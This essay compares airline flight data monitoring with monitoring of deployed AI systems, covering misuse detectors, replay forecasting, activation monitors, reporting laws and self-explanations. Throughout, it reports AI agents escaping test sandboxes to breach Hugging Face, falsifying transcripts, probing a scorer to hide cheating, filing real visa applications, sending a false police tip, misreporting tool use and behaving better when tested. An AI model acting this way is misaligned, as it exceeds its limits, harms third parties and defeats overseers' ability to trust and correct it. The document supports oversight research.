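If airlines start monitoring at different times, researchers can compare how safety changed at those that have started with how it changed over the same period at those that have not. This removes any trend that affects both groups, such as better aircraft or a drop in traffic. The comparison works best if an airline's own interest in safety does not determine when it starts.

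ICAO's extension to smaller airliners comes close to this, because it leaves out aircraft that entered service before 2027. Researchers could compare otherwise identical turboprops delivered in December 2026 and January 2027. However, an airline might monitor both, or pilots who fly both might carry improved habits from one to the other. Comparing whole airlines by when they receive their first new aircraft would probably be better, although airlines that buy new aircraft may differ from those that buy second-hand.

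Measuring what happened before monitoring started is harder, because monitoring produces most of the data. Position broadcasts could supply descent rates and ground speeds for every aircraft, but not flap settings. Airlines could also record flights for six months before giving pilots feedback, and act during that time only on serious dangers. Regulators could then choose at random which airlines started feedback first. All the airlines would have to use the same rules throughout, and keep the original recordings because the rules might change, as they did in the corporate programme.

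Such a study could measure fairly small effects on events. To detect a 10% cut in an unstable approach rate of 3.8%, it would need about 38,000 flights in each group, which 19 aircraft could make in a year at 2,000 flights each. In practice it would need more flights, spread over many airlines, because a change in training at one airline affects all its flights at once. But the study could not measure an effect on accidents. Even if the extension covered 500 aircraft making a million flights a year in total, they would take 42 years to make enough flights for one of the two groups needed to detect a halved accident rate.

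## Building the same kind of monitoring for deployed AI systems

AI developers can already do much of what an airline's monitoring team does. They record what their systems do, run software over the records to flag problems, and estimate how often those problems occur. They have made less progress on the steps that involve other people, such as asking users what happened or letting outsiders see the data.

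Most of this work concerns language models and agents. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running code or sending email.

### One agent, one night

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. The agent must ask an employee before it deletes anything. One night it deletes 40 records without asking. They really were duplicates, so nothing goes wrong and nobody notices. Like the evening approach, this is a breach of procedure that ended well, and each step of flight data monitoring has a counterpart for it:

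| Step | For the evening approach | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Speed, height, flap position | The instructions, every command and its result, the model version and the agent's permissions |
| Exceedance | Too fast at 1,000 feet | A deletion with no approval before it |
| Measurement | Speed at 1,000 feet on every flight | Records deleted in every task |
| Validation | An analyst checks for faulty data | A reviewer checks whether somebody gave approval outside the log |
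| Denominator | Approaches flown | Tasks in which the agent was able to delete records |
| Capture rate | Share of flights analysed | Share of tasks analysed |
| Asking why | The gatekeeper calls the crew | A trusted person asks the employee who set the task |
| Acting | The airline changes training, or controllers change the speed request | The company removes the permission to delete, or the developer retrains the model |

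This evidence may be spread across several companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides it into data on how models are integrated and used, data from individual applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The model's developer may see the agent's commands, but only the customer knows whether the 40 records mattered.

The rule in the table is as exact as most flight data rules, because a deletion either had an approval or did not. Rules for conversations are harder to write, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose, and no numerical limit can distinguish them. Developers therefore often give a second language model a written description of the behaviour they are looking for and have it judge each conversation. This adds a source of error that airlines' rules don't have, since the model can misjudge a conversation even when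 the record is perfect. An airline's rule can receive bad data, but it applies its limit the same way every time.

The choice of denominator also matters more than in aviation, where a flight is an obvious unit. Suppose a model misleads users in 10 of every 100,000 messages. If conversations average ten messages, up to one conversation in 1,000 is affected. If conversations then become twice as long, the rate per conversation could double even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

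### Monitors that read every conversation

Anthropic has its model Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, as *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. The output records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human reviewers. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

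On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. It is probably better suited to catching users who misuse the model than a model that misbehaves, for the same reason that airlines don't rely on pilots alone to report their own mistakes.

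Some misuse can be seen only by looking across many conversations. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. Staff see only groups above a minimum size, much as Data4Safety withholds results with too few contributors. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

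In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, in which OpenAI wrote that its monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running at the time.

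The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated, mainly by studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. According to Henry, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in each case on a small scale. Developers should therefore keep logs where the agent cannot change them. The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI said it was no longer available even to its own researchers.

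Coverage is the AI equivalent of the capture rate in flight data monitoring. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every setting in which the developer uses its own models and that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes publishing a measure of how well it oversees its agents' actions, and plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and report incidents.

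### Ninety real events among 100,000 false alarms

Suppose that 10 million conversations include 100 in which something seriously harmful happens. A monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

real events flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Only about one flag in 1,100 is real. Reviewing every flag would take about 8,300 hours at five minutes per flag. If the 10 million conversations were one day's use, the developer would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Nearly everyone whose conversation they read would have done nothing wrong, so reviewing every flag would be a privacy problem as well as an expense. Reading a random sample of the flags wouldn't help much, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about one real event.

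Airlines can check their flags by hand because the events they look for are much more common. If 4% of approaches are unstable, the same monitor would flag 360 unstable approaches and 96 stable ones in every 10,000, so 79% of its flags would be correct. Some AI misuse is also fairly common. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor had the 78% and 1% rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, about one in 14 of its flags would be correct.

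To make half the flags in the original example correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000. Adding a second monitor could achieve part of that reduction. If it also catches 90% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, reviewers would receive 81 real events and about 1,000 false alarms, and could read them all in 90 hours.

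But two language models are likely to flag the same conversations. If the second monitor repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, reviewers would have about 20,000 to check. A developer should measure the false-positive rate of the two monitors together, because multiplying their separate rates could greatly underestimate it.

Reviewers can also start with the flags that have the highest priority scores. This helps only if the scores reflect real danger, which they did not for the landings at Dubai and New Delhi. The ten events that the first monitor missed never reach a reviewer, so the developer will learn about them only from another source, such as a report by a user or a victim.

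### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can rerun a very large number of real situations with a different model, which airlines can't do with pilots. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using such reruns to estimate how a new model will behave before its public release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare the results.

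They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use and producing banned sexual content. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

In 13 cases, the rate of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The forecast got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same from the previous model. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

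The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later audited a simulated release of that model, the audit detected it without a rule written for that purpose. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

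Several limits would be familiar to an airline analyst. The sample left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI therefore learned least about those uses, as an airline would if it lost data from one region. The rates for a single model often varied more over time than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that. Anyone who compared one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

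OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it, so developers still need to test deliberately for rare disasters.

With replay, a model is also less likely than in an artificial test to recognise that it is being tested. A model that does recognise this may behave differently, as pilots may when an observer sits in the cockpit. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests.

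Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an unreleased model running real commands could cause the damage the researchers want to predict. They therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command, using the original files and records of past commands. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

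Outside researchers generally can't do this with private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When they used 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but not for verifying a developer's figures.

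### Reading the model's internal activity

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this text for signs of trouble. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this kind of monitoring may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

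Researchers are therefore trying to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe a set of activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the second model rebuilds them accurately, the description must have preserved much of the information. The autoencoders that NASA tested on landing approaches work on the same principle.

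Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to audit it. In some cases, the activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, though it had not written this anywhere. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a plausible description can be wrong. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, much as an analyst checks a suspicious bank angle against the recorded load.

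Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly describes many AI monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### What people and companies report

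AI developers also publish accounts of particular incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests without their usual safeguards, and an outside company's mistake in setting up the test environment had given them internet access. AISI reported on 4 August that, in one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

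Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Both organisations published without waiting for a full investigation, which gave other developers a chance to check their own test environments. In 1974, the airline whose plane narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles had no way to give other airlines a similar warning.

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020 and relies heavily on news coverage. It can show that a kind of harm has happened but not how often, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures never reached the press. An increase in entries could come from more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists covering AI.

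Developers can also ask users directly. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a study in which nearly 81,000 people told the company how they used AI and what they hoped and feared from it. The study was more like a survey of pilots than a gatekeeper's call, because it did not start from flagged conversations. Someone would still have to ask the employee about that night to learn that they had told the database agent it could remove obvious duplicates.

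### What the law makes developers record and report

The EU's AI Act requires counterparts to the flight recorder, the monitoring programme and the occurrence report for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

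The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including reporting serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. It differs from aviation law mainly in what counts as reportable, as does the AI Act:

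| Law | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation reporting law | A long list of events, including hard landings and continued unstable approaches | 72 hours for the pilot, then up to 72 for the airline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
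| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or the results of a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Pilots in Europe have to report many events that harmed nobody, whereas the AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. One exception is that SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither law would normally require a report about the 40 deleted records. A regulator that relied on these reports would learn about accidents but few of their precursors.

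Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for monitoring after release.

### Proposals for an AI flight recorder

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They wanted every robot and autonomous system to continuously record sensor data and its internal state, so investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. They argued that without such a record it would be hard to hold anyone responsible, and the public would be unlikely to trust the machines.

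Their model was the crash-protected recorder. Article 12 of the AI Act goes a little further, because the logs it requires are also meant to support monitoring during use. But if nobody reads a log until there is an accident, nobody will use it to catch a bad habit beforehand. Someone would need to routinely check the database agent's logged deletions against approvals, even on nights when it deleted only duplicates.

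## Where the comparison with aircraft fails

New laws or software could remove some of the differences between airliners and AI systems. For example, AI has no accident investigators with a legal right to a company's records, but a legislature could create them. Other differences would remain under any law. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, and some users work hard to avoid detection.

### Investigators who need an invitation

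After an airline crash, official investigators can demand the recorders and the airline's documents, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

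Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the breach or required anyone to disclose it.

| Role | In aviation | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
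| Speaking for the people whose data the company monitors | Pilots' unions, which negotiate how airlines may use the data | None for most users, who accept the company's terms |
| Deciding who may operate | National authorities, which license airlines | Developers of general-purpose models mostly need no licence |
| Investigating | State investigators with legal access | Researchers whom the developer lets in |
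| Keeping a public record | Investigators' reports | Databases that rely largely on press coverage |

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI incident databases cover many industries at once. The same database includes a patrol robot that drives away homeless people and a chatbot that gives dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but the remedy for one does not help with the other.

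Responsibility is also divided among more parties. An airline operates the aircraft, employs the crew and holds the data, whereas the database agent has a developer, a customer and an employee who set the task. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

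All of this could change, and some of it is changing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal in Congress for a body that could be more like aviation's investigators. Its independence would matter. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

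Airlines have already faced the hardest legal problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report on an AI failure helps prevent the next one, but also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. American airlines feared the same thing in the 1990s, and legal protection reduced that fear but did not remove it. AI's lack of institutions is therefore a serious weakness today, but it does not show that the method cannot work.

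### Other people's words

Flight data monitoring uses numerical data about the aircraft. It does not use cockpit voice recordings, which are the nearest equivalent to a chatbot's logs. AI developers can't exclude words in the same way, because a chatbot's words are the behaviour they need to monitor.

Airlines also had to protect sensitive data and found ways to do so. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a study of why self-driving car companies withhold crash data, cites flight data monitoring as proof that competitors can continuously learn from each other with suitable procedures. It also points to medical registries, which must balance patients' privacy against the need to learn. AI developers can protect privacy by showing their staff grouped summaries instead of conversations. An agent's commands are also often less personal than a chat.

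Removing names works less well for conversations than for flight recordings. A recording without the pilot's name still shows that an approach was 24 knots too fast. But a threat may be serious only because of who it names, and a description of a rare illness can identify the patient even without a name. People also write about friends and relatives who never agreed to be monitored. Better tools can reduce the loss of privacy, but understanding individual cases will always require some.

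### Baselines that last a few months

OpenAI's replay study covered four models in about seven months. At that pace, no model will last long enough for an analyst to apply the airline control-chart test of eight months in a row on the same side of the baseline. Air traffic services change their systems more cautiously. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that they often have to run changes in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using them.

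Developers have far more data than airlines, which makes up for much of this. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a million conversations will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A large developer could collect that many conversations in a day. If it keeps its old models, it can also run the old and new ones on the same conversations, so a change of model disrupts its baseline less than the pandemic disrupted the airline's.

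Replay cannot cover uses that did not exist when the developer collected the conversations. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) lists unforeseen capabilities and unpredictable uses among the ways AI differs from aviation software. New software might change how an airliner lands, but the airliner will still be used to carry passengers, whereas people might start using a new AI model for a different task, such as writing contracts.

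### Limits that people dispute

A wing stalls beyond a certain angle, whatever the pilots believe. No physical law fixes the point at which a chatbot's answer becomes unacceptable.

Aviation's limits are less firm than this contrast suggests. The evening approach was unstable under the airline's rule but probably stable under Data4Safety's. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that even ICAO's definition of a "serious incident", which decides whether a country must investigate, is open to individual interpretation.

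An agent's operator can write down its limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses, which most AI reporting laws leave out.

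Hoefer applies the definition to a recent case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Recognizing that the model had left the practice environment did not require judging whether the applications were harmful.

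Reviewers could still disagree about how to apply the definition, since it covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, and about whether deleting 40 duplicate records was "significant". Aviation has similar borderline cases. Conversations are harder to judge, because two reviewers may agree on every fact about an answer on abortion or euthanasia and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. A developer can publish its own standard and apply it consistently, but its rates will mean little to anyone who rejects that standard.

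### Asking a model why

An airline's gatekeeper can ask the pilots why an approach was fast, and a developer can ask the database agent why it deleted the records. The agent will answer fluently, but its answer may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt language models' explanations of their own decisions. It argues that models have no access to the internal processes that generate their output, that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that the explanation may be coherent but false, either shaped to please the user or made up.

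Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by how useful they were. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the patient had heart disease, with an explanation. Other models then had to predict what the first model would answer about a slightly different patient. They did this once without the explanation and once with it:

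gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If the predictions were right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82.5% with it, the gain would be 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

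Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The men died both times, so its choices cannot have been based on a preference for not intervening.

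These were yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, much simpler than the work an agent does overnight. Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

Training may help models describe themselves accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model's faithfulness score rose to 0.83 as it learned a decision task, without being trained to describe itself. The paper also considers whether a true description has the same internal cause as the behaviour, since a model could be right about itself by coincidence. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations kept up with changes in their behaviour, even though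 the explanations they were trained on stayed the same.

Pilots can also be wrong about themselves, as the captain at Gibraltar was about how he held the stick. But a developer can rerun an incident many times from the same starting point, which an airline cannot do. Suppose a developer restarts the database agent 100 times, and it deletes records without asking in 60 of the runs. The developer then removes one sentence from the instructions, and the agent does this in only 5 of another 100 runs. That sentence is very probably a cause, even if the agent's own account differs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. With that access, they could sometimes establish causes more reliably than a gatekeeper can, although a model's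 own account would remain weak evidence.

### Harm that happens elsewhere

An aircraft's recorder shows within seconds that it has run off a runway, but the harm from a chatbot's bad advice may come weeks after the conversation, too late to appear in the log. In September 2025, the father of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide told a US Senate panel that ChatGPT had encouraged his son's harmful thinking. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the parents had also sued OpenAI. These are allegations, but they illustrate how a developer may first learn of a possible harm from a bereaved family.

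Faulty code can take even longer to do damage, and the company it harms may not know that an AI wrote it. Developers can miss the effects of even their own tests. Hoefer describes a model at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

Some harms in aviation also develop slowly, such as metal fatigue and exposure to cabin fumes, but medicine has more experience with harms of this kind. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects for years after approving a drug, and *Beyond Training* considers this a better model than aviation for monitoring what AI systems can do. A hospital that uses AI could compare the system's advice with what later happened to its patients.

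Checking a general chatbot's effects in a similar way would mean following users into their private lives. It would also be hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot, whereas an engineer can calculate whether a long landing used up the runway. Monitoring can therefore cover much of what an AI system does but far less of its effects. Reports from users, families and victims matter more for AI than crew reports do for airlines.

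### One fault in every copy

Copies of a model are identical, whereas pilots learn from different instructors and have bad days at different times. Copies can also influence each other. In the Hugging Face breach, roughly 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

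Suppose each of an airline's 1,000 pilots has a 1% chance of having some dangerous habit, independently of the others. The airline will have about ten such pilots, and monitoring will probably find some of them. Now suppose a new model has a 1% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and the developer runs 1,000 copies. The expected number of flawed copies is still ten, but because the copies are identical, either none of them has the flaw or all 1,000 do.

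A good record is therefore less reassuring for AI than for aircraft. If a developer has released 20 models without such a flaw, the chance that the next one has it could still be as high as 14%, no matter how many conversations went well.

Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes. If every employer uses the same model to screen applicants, a person it wrongly rejects will be turned down by all of them.

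Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

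*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if excessive caution were the only flaw they shared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, which is stronger evidence. A developer that uses one model to monitor another should therefore test whether they miss the same things.

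Airlines have shared faults too. The software mismatch on the A330 could affect any aircraft with the same versions, and crews across one airline approached too fast because they had misread a manual. A shared fault is easier to fix in a model, since a developer can update every copy at once, while an airline has to retrain its pilots in groups. A developer can also release a new model to 1% of its users first, so that a flaw affects fewer people before anyone notices it.

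A staged release works for faults that appear quickly, but it would not have caught one that took two months to detect, like the false police tip, unless the developer had waited that long. Identical copies do not fail independently, so developers can only limit the damage from a shared flaw.

### When the monitored try to avoid detection

Pilots may fly in ways that improve their measured results, or take more care when someone is watching. This problem is milder for airlines than for AI monitoring because very few pilots are trying to crash, whereas some people use AI to commit fraud or break into computers, and will rephrase a request or open a new account when a monitor stops them.

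The model may also make monitoring less reliable by behaving better when it recognises a test. Two legal researchers quoted by Common Dreams say the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to find out how the automated scoring worked so that it would not catch them cheating. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make oversight of AI systems possible are weakening.

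Developers have some good defences. Tests that replay real conversations are hard for a model to recognise, and the US agencies' guidance calls for logs that are difficult to tamper with. But a developer that trains a model until it stops triggering a monitor may teach it to evade the monitor without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

Fraud detection and computer security are closer models than aviation for detecting misuse of AI, because a detection rule becomes less effective once the people it is meant to catch have read it. A rule for long landings still works when every pilot knows it, since the main way to avoid triggering it is to touch down earlier on the runway. European operators can publish the accident precursors they monitor for any airline to use, but AI developers have to keep some of their rules secret and let outsiders check them in confidence.
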